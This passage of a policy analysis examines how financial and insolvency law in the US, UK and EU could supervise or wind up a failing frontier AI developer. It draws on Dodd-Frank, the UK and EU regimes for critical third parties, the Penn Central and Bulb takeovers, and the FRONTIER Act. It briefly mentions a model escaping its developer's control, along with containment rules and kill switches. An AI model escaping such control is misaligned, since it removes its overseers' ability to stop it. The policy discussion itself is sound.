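Scholars at the Hoover Institution proposed a new "chapter 14" of the bankruptcy law for large financial companies as an alternative to Title II. A judge would remain in charge, with help from financial experts, and regulators could start a case and take part in it. Later versions added a quick transfer of the healthy business to a bridge company, much like the FDIC's plan for banks. The House passed several bills based on this approach between 2014 and 2017, but none became law. In 2018 the Treasury recommended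 adopting chapter 14 while keeping Title II for emergencies.

Supporters of the proposed Chapter 14 would rather have a judge apply known rules in public than let an agency decide which creditors to favor. Its main weakness is that a failed company would have no access to the Orderly Liquidation Fund, so it would need a private lender, possibly in the middle of a panic.

The case for special procedures is weaker for Developer X than it was for Lehman. Derivatives caused much of the damage in Lehman's bankruptcy because ordinary bankruptcy rules let trading partners cancel them. But those rules stop most suppliers and landlords from cancelling their contracts, usually for longer than Title II's 90 days. Chapter 11 also lets a company keep its managers while it looks for a buyer, which might help a developer keep its researchers.

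Chapter 11 cannot guarantee the cash a company needs to keep operating. LyondellBasell, a chemical company, borrowed about $8 billion in new money and refinanced debt after its 2009 bankruptcy filing, one of the largest private loans of this kind. Developer X might need that much to serve its existing customers for six months, and $20 billion to keep training as well. When General Motors went bankrupt the same year as LyondellBasell, it needed about $33 billion, which the US and Canadian governments provided.

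## Laws that already reach essential firms outside finance

Developer X falls outside both Dodd-Frank powers because it earns too little from finance. Under several other laws, financial regulators can supervise a technology company because banks depend on its service, whatever its main business is. They can check how reliably the company operates, but they cannot wind it up under any of these laws.

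Governments have also intervened in failing companies outside finance that they were afraid to let close. The United States took over a bankrupt railroad's lines in the 1970s, and Britain recently kept an energy supplier and a steelworks running. These cases are a better guide to what officials could do with Developer X once it ran out of money.

### Payment systems and the cloud request

Title VIII of Dodd-Frank lets the Council designate "financial market utilities", organizations that run systems that move payments or securities among financial institutions. It designated eight in July 2012, according to *Potential FSOC Scrutiny of “Big Tech” Firms* (2024), a memo by the law firm Cravath. They include the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Depository Trust Company, which holds most US shares for brokers and banks.

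The Council must find that a utility's failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems among financial institutions and so threaten the financial system. The required vote is the same as for a Title I designation. The Federal Reserve, or the securities or derivatives regulator, then examines the utility and sets standards for its risk management, collateral and financial resources. A designated utility can also have an account at the Federal Reserve and borrow from it in an emergency, which a Title I designation does not allow.

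In July 2019 Capital One, a large US bank, disclosed that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans from servers the bank rented from Amazon. The next month two House members, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Council to consider designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as financial market utilities.

The Council designated none of them, most likely because of the definition of a utility, which requires a firm to run a "multilateral system" for transferring, clearing or settling transactions. A cloud company rents computers to each bank separately, and the banks move money through systems the cloud company does not own. The Treasury's 2023 study of banks' reliance on the cloud did not propose designation.

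Developer X would fall outside the definition for the same reason, unless it ran a network that carried AI agents' payments between banks.

Title VIII also lets the Council designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity, which brings every financial institution that carries it out under the new standards. A financial institution here is any company engaged in financial activities, however small their share of its revenue. Developer X might qualify as one because it processes data for banks. The activities the Council can designate include managing the risks of transactions in progress, which might cover checking payments for fraud.

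Suppose ten large banks used Developer X's model to approve payments. The Council could designate automated payment approval, and regulators could require each bank to keep a tested backup. Supervising Developer X would be harder, because the company could argue that the banks approve the payments and that it only supplies software. Even if the Council won that argument, the standards would cover only the payment work, not the company's data center contracts or its training of new models.

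As of February 2024, the Council had never designated an activity or published rules for doing so, according to Cravath. In December 2023, Rohit Chopra, a Council member who then ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said the Council was "actively evaluating" a first use of this power. He was worried about large technology companies, including those that supply AI models to finance.

### Examining a bank's suppliers

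The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives US bank regulators a simpler tool. When a bank pays another company to do certain work, the bank's regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The act covers bookkeeping, accounting, "statistical, or similar functions", a phrase broad enough to include a model that scores loan applications or checks payments.

If a bank hired Developer X to screen payments tomorrow, the act would let examiners ask to see how the service worked. The act has no 85 percent test, and it does not require the Council to vote or anyone to find a threat to financial stability.

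Regulators have used the act to examine large technology companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon office in Virginia in April 2019. Amazon let them read documents on its laptops but not take anything away. Examiners can pass their findings to a supplier's bank customers, who may press for changes the examiners want. Since 2022, suppliers have had to warn their bank customers about computer-security incidents that seriously disrupt a covered service for four hours or more.

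Regulators do not normally announce which suppliers they examine, so they could have examined an AI developer without the public knowing. They may have less access to the developer when a bank buys a model through a cloud company, because the bank's contract is with the cloud company and the developer could dispute whether it is performing work for the bank.

An examination also covers only the work the supplier does for banks. Examiners might notice that Developer X was short of cash and warn the banks, but they could not order it to raise capital or stop signing data center contracts.

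### Britain's critical third parties

Britain and the European Union have gone further than the United States by naming the suppliers that matter most to finance and supervising them directly. Banks there also depend heavily on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by two UK regulators found third-party AI in 53 percent of financial firms' most important AI systems.

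In 2021, a Bank of England committee warned that British banks' reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament responded in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets HM Treasury, the finance ministry, designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury generally acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators.

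The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026. They covered the British or European companies through which Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle sell cloud services, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. Google and Microsoft build models, but regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole.

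The Bank of England and two other regulators can demand information from these companies, test their resilience, and make and enforce rules. Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, including managing risk effectively and being open with regulators, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

More detailed requirements oblige a supplier to prepare for the end of any critical service, including its transfer to another provider where possible. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a living will. For example, Developer X might have to work out in advance how a bank would move its fraud checks to a rival's model. But the plan would not provide money to keep the old model running in the meantime.

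The Treasury may designate AI developers next. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers, and so far it has designated the cloud providers but not the AI providers. After the July designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury still expects to designate only a small number of suppliers.

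Regulators will soon have better evidence for choosing which suppliers to oversee. From March 18, 2027, new rules will require financial firms to report on their suppliers, and the reports should show how many firms use the same AI model. The regulators are consulting until January 19 on how to recover the cost of their oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

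### The EU's list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology service contracts. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used those registers to identify the suppliers that supported important functions, then notified the candidates and let them respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

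They published their first list of 19 critical providers on November 18, 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sets out the four criteria: how much damage a large failure would do, how important the provider's customers are, how concentrated the reliance on it is, and how easily customers could replace it. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) notes that the list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services.

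No dedicated AI developer is on the list, but officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, said such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. One of them, Marc Andries, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The officials gave no timetable.

DORA lets a supplier that has not been designated apply for designation. A company might want to apply because supervision could reassure cautious banks. Morgan Lewis expects designated suppliers to point to this supervision to reassure customers during negotiations.

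A lead overseer, one of the three authorities, can request information, inspect the company and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. Developer X earns $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day, so it could be fined up to $1.6 million a day, or roughly $300 million over six months.

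The supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but the authorities can then publicize its refusal. As a last resort, regulators can make financial firms suspend their use of the service or end their contracts with the supplier. That threat is strong against a solvent supplier, but a failing one would lose revenue just when it needed cash, and its bank customers might have nowhere else to go.

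Much of the suppliers' work happens outside Europe. The Dora third-party list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). An American AI developer's EU subsidiary might have a sales team and a few lawyers while the model, its engineers and its chip contracts stayed in the United States.

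The resilience rules also deal better with outages than with bad answers. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a model that scores loan applications for a new group of customers. Its scores gradually become less accurate, but the bank's monitoring finds nothing wrong because the model still responds on time. A developer short of money could cause a similar problem by cutting its testing staff or moving customers to a cheaper model.

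If Developer X became insolvent, neither the British nor the European regulators could use these regimes to hold off its creditors, replace its managers or lend it money. They would have to leave that to a bankruptcy court, probably an American one.

### Penn Central

The United States once took over a large part of an industry because a company outside finance went bankrupt. The company, Penn Central, was the biggest railroad in the Northeast. Two competitors merged to form it in 1968, and by 1970 it was losing close to $1 million a day.

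The Nixon administration tried to arrange a $200 million government-guaranteed loan for Penn Central under the Defense Production Act, the law under which OpenAI sought federal support in 2025. Members of Congress objected, and the administration withdrew the guarantee. Penn Central filed for bankruptcy on June 21, 1970.

The company also owed more than $80 million in commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. Investors became afraid to buy other companies' commercial paper, so the Federal Reserve made it easier for banks to lend to those companies. The railroad's failure disturbed the financial system, but the Federal Reserve calmed the market without rescuing the railroad. Officials could respond in the same way if Developer X's failure made investors afraid to lend to financially sound AI companies.

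Factories and power stations across the Northeast relied on Penn Central's trains, and the bankruptcy rules for railroads did not allow trustees to simply stop running them and sell the track. The railroad kept operating at a loss, which left less and less for its creditors. By 1973 the judge in charge was warning that operating this way much longer would violate the creditors' constitutional rights.

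Congress responded with the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973, which President Nixon signed in January 1974. Under the act, a new federal agency would choose which lines to keep, and a new company, Conrail, would run them. Penn Central and several other bankrupt railroads had to hand over the chosen lines in exchange for Conrail shares and other securities. Until the transfer, the railroads could not stop a service without the agency's permission.

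Penn Central's creditors sued under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. They said the act took their property first by forcing the railroad to keep running at a loss, which used up their money, and then by making them give up the lines for shares that might be worthless.

The Supreme Court upheld the act in December 1974, in *Blanchette v. Connecticut General Insurance Corporations*. Without deciding whether the government had taken the creditors' property, it held that they could sue the government in the Court of Claims for the difference if the securities turned out to be worth too little or the forced losses went too far. The government could therefore act first and compensate the creditors later, as long as a court could order it to pay.

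By most estimates, the whole rescue cost the federal government roughly $7 billion. Conrail began running trains in April 1976, almost six years after the bankruptcy, and kept losing money. Penn Central's estate argued with the government for years about what the lines would have been worth without a rescue, and in 1981 it received about $2.1 billion, including interest.

Conrail became profitable only after Congress loosened the rules on freight prices in 1980 and, in 1981, made it easier to drop lines and cut jobs. The government sold its 85 percent stake to the public in March 1987 for about $1.65 billion, and Conrail paid the government another $300 million. That left about $5 billion unrecovered, before counting inflation or interest, although a shutdown would also have cost a great deal.

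### Bulb

Britain has a standing procedure called special administration for companies that provide services their customers cannot do without. Parliament has written versions of it for water companies, railways, energy suppliers and others. A court appoints administrators, as in an ordinary insolvency, but their first duty is to keep the service running. They protect creditors' interests only as far as that duty allows.

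The first energy supplier to go through it was Bulb, which sold gas and electricity to about 1.6 million households. Bulb owned no power stations or pipes and bought its energy on the wholesale market. In 2021, wholesale prices rose far above what a government price cap let Bulb charge.

When a small energy supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, normally transfers its customers to another company within days. Bulb had too many customers for that, since a new supplier would have had to buy energy for all of them at record prices. Ofgem applied to the High Court with the government's consent, and administrators took over Bulb in November 2021.

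The government lent them the money to buy energy. In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, put the total cost at £6.5 billion. Octopus Energy, a rival, took over the customers the next month. By March 2023 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, put government funding at about £3 billion and the expected loss at only £246 million. Octopus has since repaid that funding, so the final loss appears to have been small at most.

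Much of the difference was luck. The administrators bought energy at the daily market price instead of fixing prices in advance, and prices fell sharply that winter. If prices had risen, the public would have lost more, and the law would have let the government recover the shortfall from energy companies, which would have passed it on to households across the country.

Three of Octopus's competitors challenged the sale in court, complaining about the public support that came with it. They lost, but an AI developer could easily raise the same complaint if the government paid one of its competitors to take over Developer X's customers.

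### British Steel

In April 2025 British Steel had not gone into insolvency, but ministers said its Chinese owner, Jingye, had stopped ordering the raw materials needed for the company's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. These were the last in Britain that made steel from iron ore, and Jingye said they were losing about £700,000 a day. A blast furnace that cools down without preparation may never work again.

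Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, during its Easter break, and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The act lets a minister order a steel company to keep using equipment that would otherwise fall out of use, if the minister thinks keeping it in use is in the public interest. The minister can direct the company to buy materials and keep employing staff. If the company refuses, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. Disobeying an order can lead to up to two years in prison.

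Officials used the new powers to secure coal and iron ore, and the furnaces stayed lit. The act left Jingye as the plant's owner while the government paid to run it, spending more than £200 million by the end of 2025.

### Comparing the takeovers

| | Penn Central | Bulb | British Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bankruptcy, with no workable private plan | The company could not pay its debts, and Ofgem could not easily move its customers | Equipment was about to fall out of use; no insolvency needed |
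| Who decides | Congress passed a law, and a new agency chose the lines | A court, on Ofgem's application with the government's consent | One minister, without going to court |
| First aim | Keep trains running in the Northeast | Keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost | Keep the blast furnaces working |
| Who pays | Creditors at first, then federal taxpayers | The government lends, the buyer repays, and energy customers cover any shortfall | The company in principle, mostly the government in practice |
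| Creditor protection | Securities in exchange for the lines, and a right to sue for the difference | Administrators protect creditors when this does not endanger supply | Ministers may set up a compensation scheme, but the act fixes no amount |

Neither British law makes creditors a promise as clear as the guaranteed minimum in Title II.

### What carries over to chips, staff and model weights

Bulb's administration is the best model for Developer X because the administrators had to supply customers only until someone else could. Administrators of Developer X could likewise keep the service running only until banks had moved to other AI models.

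Moving customers from one AI developer's model to another's would take longer than moving households from Bulb to Octopus. The gas was the same, so the households did not have to test anything. A bank would have to test a new model, and might need to run it alongside the old one for months.

Computing prices would matter to Developer X roughly as energy prices mattered to Bulb. If administrators rented chips by the day during a shortage, the cost of a six-month rescue could easily double. A longer contract would fix the price, but if customers left early, the administrators would be paying for chips they no longer needed.

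Delay is also expensive because chips lose value quickly. Railroad track was still useful after Penn Central's six years in bankruptcy, but six years is twice the life of a chip that lasts three. If chips that cost $30 billion lost value evenly over three years, they would lose about $11 billion in the 13 months that Bulb spent in administration before the transfer. Passing a law after the company had failed, as Congress did for the railroads, would therefore be much too slow.

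Model weights are easier to preserve than a blast furnace. Officials could store a copy for years at almost no cost and restart the model once they had enough chips, so switching it off would not destroy it. This weakens the argument for an emergency law like Britain's, at least for the model itself, though banks that rely on it every hour would still have an urgent problem.

The steel act also depends on the assets being in one place. Officials could enter the Scunthorpe works and run it. Developer X's weights sit in several data centers that other companies own, and some of those centers may be abroad. An order to Developer X alone would achieve little if a data center's owner cut off the power, so the government would need authority over the owners too.

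The three takeovers offer little guidance on keeping staff. A government that orders a company to keep employing people still cannot order those people to stay. Conrail had more workers than it needed, and Congress had promised long-serving railroad employees years of income if they lost their jobs. Developer X's administrators would instead have to spend that kind of money to persuade people to stay.

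*Blanchette* matters most if the government wants to force Developer X to continue at its creditors' expense. If six more months of service used up $4 billion, the creditors could argue that the government had taken it from them. Their case would be stronger than the railroad creditors' because Developer X, unlike the railroads, has never accepted a legal duty to serve the public. The government could avoid most of the dispute by paying those losses itself.

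## Drafting a designation and liquidation law for AI developers

Congress could write a separate law for AI developers instead of trying to fit them into Dodd-Frank. It would have to decide which companies to cover, what kind of harm to prevent, and what should happen to a developer that runs out of money. Politicians, companies and campaigners have published proposals that settle some of these questions. Of the main proposals, only the one from New Consensus includes a procedure for a failing developer.

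The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, deals with catastrophic accidents and misuse. Six House members from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft behind it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced AI. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

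### Which companies to cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Officials can apply this test before anyone uses the model, but it may miss powerful models trained with fewer operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less computing than the threshold. They also expect disputes over what to count, such as failed training runs or computing used to generate synthetic training data. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing.

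Computing power is an even weaker test for a liquidation law, because it does not measure how many customers or lenders depend on a company. A developer could train a huge model, sell almost nothing and close without hurting anyone but its investors.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, chips, models or advanced robotics. The bill calls these companies "systemically important", but it has no test of whether their failure would harm anyone else.

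Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to designate developers by how much they spend. Their sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to this year. Spending changes more slowly than the technology, and a high threshold excludes small companies. Developers could try to split their spending among several companies, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one.

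The FRONTIER Act counts a developer together with its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a subsidiary the developer owns directly. Adding "directly or indirectly" would fix this.

New Consensus would have officials make a finding about each company based on its size, its links to the financial system, whether health care, energy, finance or government depends on it, and whether customers could find a substitute. This test comes closest to the real concern, but a company can dispute every part of the finding, as MetLife did with its own designation.

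The table applies the tests to three companies. It also includes a test from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The new developer has no sales, has spent $500 million on a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and plans to spend $2 billion this year.

| Test | Developer X | New developer | Owner of Developer X's data centers |
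|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies that earn and spend more | Yes, with the most duties | Yes, with the fewest duties | No |
| ARI: 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sanders's bill: $200 million a year in AI receipts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
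| New Consensus: a finding about size and dependence | Probably | Probably not | Possibly |

A drafter could use spending to decide which companies must report to the government, and a finding to decide which of those to designate.

### What harm counts

A law that covered only threats to financial stability would be hard to use against a single developer, because most AI debt belongs to other companies.

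The loss of an essential service is easier to measure. If a bank needs four months to move its fraud checks to another model, and a bankrupt developer can keep its model running for only six weeks, the bank would go about 11 weeks without the service. A drafter should name the services that count as essential, because almost any popular product has customers who would call it that. The law should also consider what customers can do for themselves. A bank that had already tested a second model might not lose the service.

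The FRONTIER Act covers catastrophic misuse and accidents where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Representative Suhas Subramanyam later pushed for added rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

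The FRONTIER Act's definition of property excludes any fall in the value of shares, so neither a market crash that cost investors trillions of dollars nor a developer's bankruptcy would be a catastrophe under the bill.

A law could cover more than one of these harms, but it should require a separate finding for each, because a developer's risk of bankruptcy is independent of whether its models are dangerous. If officials designated a developer because its model could help someone build a weapon, capital rules would not reduce that danger.

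### Who decides

New Consensus proposes a Technology Stability Oversight Council made up of the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the federal cybersecurity agency, and a new body called FDIC-Tech. A council can combine several kinds of expertise, but this one has no seat for the Federal Reserve, which knows the most about the banks that might be in trouble. Such a body can also easily go years without designating anyone, as the existing Council has.

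A single agency can act faster. The FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Department in charge, with a new under secretary who would write rules and license outside organizations to assess the largest developers. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

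The weakness of this choice is its heavy reliance on one official's judgment. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its two newest models. Two critics of AI regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, warned that such unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. This is a good argument against giving officials broad discretion, but it also supports a law that specifies when they may act.

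Anthropic has since proposed its own law. It had already asked for government power to block dangerous AI, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would also use the Commerce Department, but a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

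Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that under this draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Evaluators might then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. ARI would start with government examiners instead, modeled partly on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. Licensed private evaluators could take over some of the work later.

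The Trump administration has considered a body closer to the industry. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees brokers and collects its funding from them. That week, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal, in which a board of technical experts would test models at the industry's expense. At the time, President Trump had not reviewed the administration's plan, and officials had not settled what the body would test or who would fund it.

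An industry body could probably hire better engineers than a government agency, but it should not decide whether to close a company, because its members would be judging a competitor whose customers they wanted. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, does not wind up failed brokers. A separate organization, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, asks a court to appoint a trustee. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A drafter could let an industry body run the tests while leaving designation to government agencies and takeovers to a court.

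### What triggers a takeover

Insolvency is the narrower trigger, and courts regularly decide whether a company can pay its debts. New Consensus proposes acting when a company is "failing or likely to fail", which doesn't specify how likely or how soon failure must be. Investors often fund a developer through years of losses, so losses alone are a poor sign of failure. A clearer test would be whether the company can pay the bills due in the next 30 days.

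The government needs a different power to deal with unsafe conduct. The FRONTIER Act, the Anthropic draft and ARI's blueprint would all let the government stop a model without taking the company from its owners.

| Proposal | Power over the company or its models | Procedure if the company runs out of money |
|---|---|---|
| New Consensus | Government control, then conversion into a public utility | Yes |
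| Sanders's bill | Half the shares, with seats on the board | None |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | None |
| Anthropic's draft | A court can block a model | None reported |
| ARI | Officials can halt or recall a model for a short time | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Left for legislators to decide | None |
| FINRA-style body | Safety tests, with details undecided | None reported |

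Bank regulators can close a bank in an "unsafe or unsound condition" even if it can still pay its debts. But AI developers, unlike banks, have never agreed to such close supervision. Seizing a solvent Developer X would also put $150 billion of shareholders' equity under government control, even though switching off one model might remove the danger.

A stronger power would be useful if the company ignored an order to stop. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Developer X earns about $164 million a day, so a single daily fine might not deter it, although the bill also makes willful violations a crime. As a last resort, a court could put an outside custodian in charge of the model and the computers running it. The custodian should not be able to sell the company, and the appointment should end once the danger passes.

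Safety orders can also cause insolvency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with possible renewal. If the orders stopped all of Developer X's sales for 135 days, it would lose about $22 billion in revenue. It already uses about $2 billion of cash a month, so unless it cut costs, it would need about $31 billion to last the 135 days. One official could therefore push a solvent company into another official's liquidation procedure. If a safety order caused the cash shortage, a court should review that order before anyone takes over the company.

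Sanders's bill would give the government a large role before any trouble began. Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of the total, and would owe more whenever it issued shares later. A developer with one billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury for no payment. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors to promote worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency, among other aims.

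These directors might stop a company from borrowing too much, but the bill gives them no way to keep the service running if the company fails. The bill might even make failure more likely, because it would require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. A developer owned by a profitable advertising or software company would lose its parent's support, much as GE Capital would have if General Electric had been unable to guarantee its debts.

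### What to preserve and what to switch off

Under the New Consensus plan, FDIC-Tech could forbid a failing company from deleting its code, data or model weights. Its orders would override contracts and any "kill switch" designed to destroy these assets. This could protect weights that may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and preserve evidence of safety problems that managers might want to delete.

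A blanket order to preserve everything could do harm. It could rule out a kill switch that may be part of the plan for containing a dangerous model, or prevent a developer from deleting patient records that a hospital shared on condition that they be deleted. New Consensus would also give academic and nonprofit researchers access to the weights under safety rules. That could produce useful research, but each additional copy of the weights would need protection.

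A law could give the receiver separate instructions for each kind of asset.

| Asset | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|
| Models behind essential services | Keep them running until customers have moved, up to a fixed limit |
| Other models | Sell them, or switch them off and store secure copies |
| Unfinished training runs | Save the work and stop, unless a buyer will pay to continue |
| Models under a safety order | Keep them off, and sell them only with the consent of the agency that issued the order |
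| Customers' data | Return or delete it as the law and the original contracts require |
| Safety tests and incident records | Keep them for regulators and the buyer |

The receiver would also need clear authority to switch off a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Commerce Secretary. If the receiver turned off Developer X's model for that reason, a creditor could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to do so.

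New Consensus would then turn a failed developer into a nonprofit research institute and a failed data center company into a public computing service. This would keep the assets away from a larger rival, but the institute would still need money. If Developer X stopped training and lost a third of its revenue, it would have a shortfall of about $8 billion a year. The plan's ban on mass layoffs would make that shortfall harder to reduce.

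The rules FDIC-Tech would use to price the company would probably be challenged in court. It would count physical assets at their liquidation value, and software only if it had already earned revenue. A newly trained model not yet on sale would be valued at zero, even if a rival had offered $20 billion for it, and the creditors would demand the difference.

The government would also take over the company's senior debt. Suppose Developer X had borrowed $30 billion against chips now worth $20 billion. In bankruptcy, the lenders might recover little of the other $10 billion. If the government repaid the debt in full, it would rescue those lenders, which seems to conflict with the plan's opposition to bailouts.

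### Who pays

Title II charges any shortfall to large financial firms. A $10 billion charge shared among firms with $25 trillion in assets would cost them 40 cents per $1,000 of assets. An AI law would probably charge AI developers instead, and there are far fewer of them.

Suppose there are five developers the size of Developer X and one fails, leaving a $10 billion shortfall. The other four have $240 billion of revenue between them, so they could cover it with a charge of just under 1 percent of revenue for five years. If two failed in a slump that cut every developer's revenue by a third, the three survivors would have $120 billion of revenue and a $20 billion shortfall to cover. They would be losing money themselves, and the charge might cause another to fail.

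New Consensus would collect premiums in advance, with riskier companies paying more, and add a tax on advanced chips and large training runs. This avoids having to raise the money during a crash, but the fund would take years to build. A premium of 1 percent of revenue from all five developers would raise $3 billion a year, so the fund would hold only $6 billion if one failed after two years.

Each developer could instead set aside money for its own failure. Owners of US nuclear plants must set aside money to dismantle their plants, often in trust funds. Developer X would need about $8 billion to serve its existing customers for six months. If it borrowed that money at 7 percent and the trust earned 4 percent, the trust would cost it $240 million a year. That is a large expense, but the plan would not depend on rivals being healthy when Developer X failed.

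The government might still have to lend if the trust ran out. The law could let the Treasury recover its loan first from the sale of the company, then from the customers who received the extended service. A bank that chose not to test a second model would then bear some of the cost of that choice.

### What courts review, and how fast

The proposals to stop dangerous models differ most over whether officials or a judge should act first.

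| Law or proposal | Who acts first | Time limit | What the court considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title II | The Treasury asks a court in secret, unless the company consents | Granted automatically after 24 hours without a ruling | Two findings, with deference to the Treasury |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | The order, after a hearing in which the Secretary must justify it |
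| ARI | A senior official | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more time | Whether there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | No order until the judge rules | Every question, "without deference" to the government or evaluators |

Anthropic's draft would protect developers best against an arbitrary order, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge studied the evidence. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The delay is a more serious problem than that omission, which may matter less than Calvin suggests because the government could win only by showing an imminent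 risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. The wording Anthropic called "not precise enough" concerns a separate issue, namely which state laws the bill would override.

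ARI's 72-hour rule is a better compromise for safety orders. Officials can act at once, but they must soon defend the order before a judge. The order stays in force while the judge considers the case, and lapses if the judge does not rule within a fixed period.

The law can allow more time for court review of an insolvency takeover than Title II does. Developer X borrows mostly for longer periods than a bank does, so a week's review would do it less damage if creditors could not seize its assets in the meantime. A week would also let the judge review every finding instead of only two. Some staff and suppliers might leave when they heard about the case, but the law could let the company pay them from its trust during the hearing.

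### The case against a special law

Designation could lead a developer's lenders to expect a rescue, and an industry-financed fund could strengthen that expectation. Sanders's bill could also strengthen it, because the government would lose half the value of any company it allowed to fail. The bill bars using its fund to save an insolvent company, but a later Congress could use other money or repeal the ban. To make lenders expect losses, a law should exclude a developer's debts from any government guarantee.

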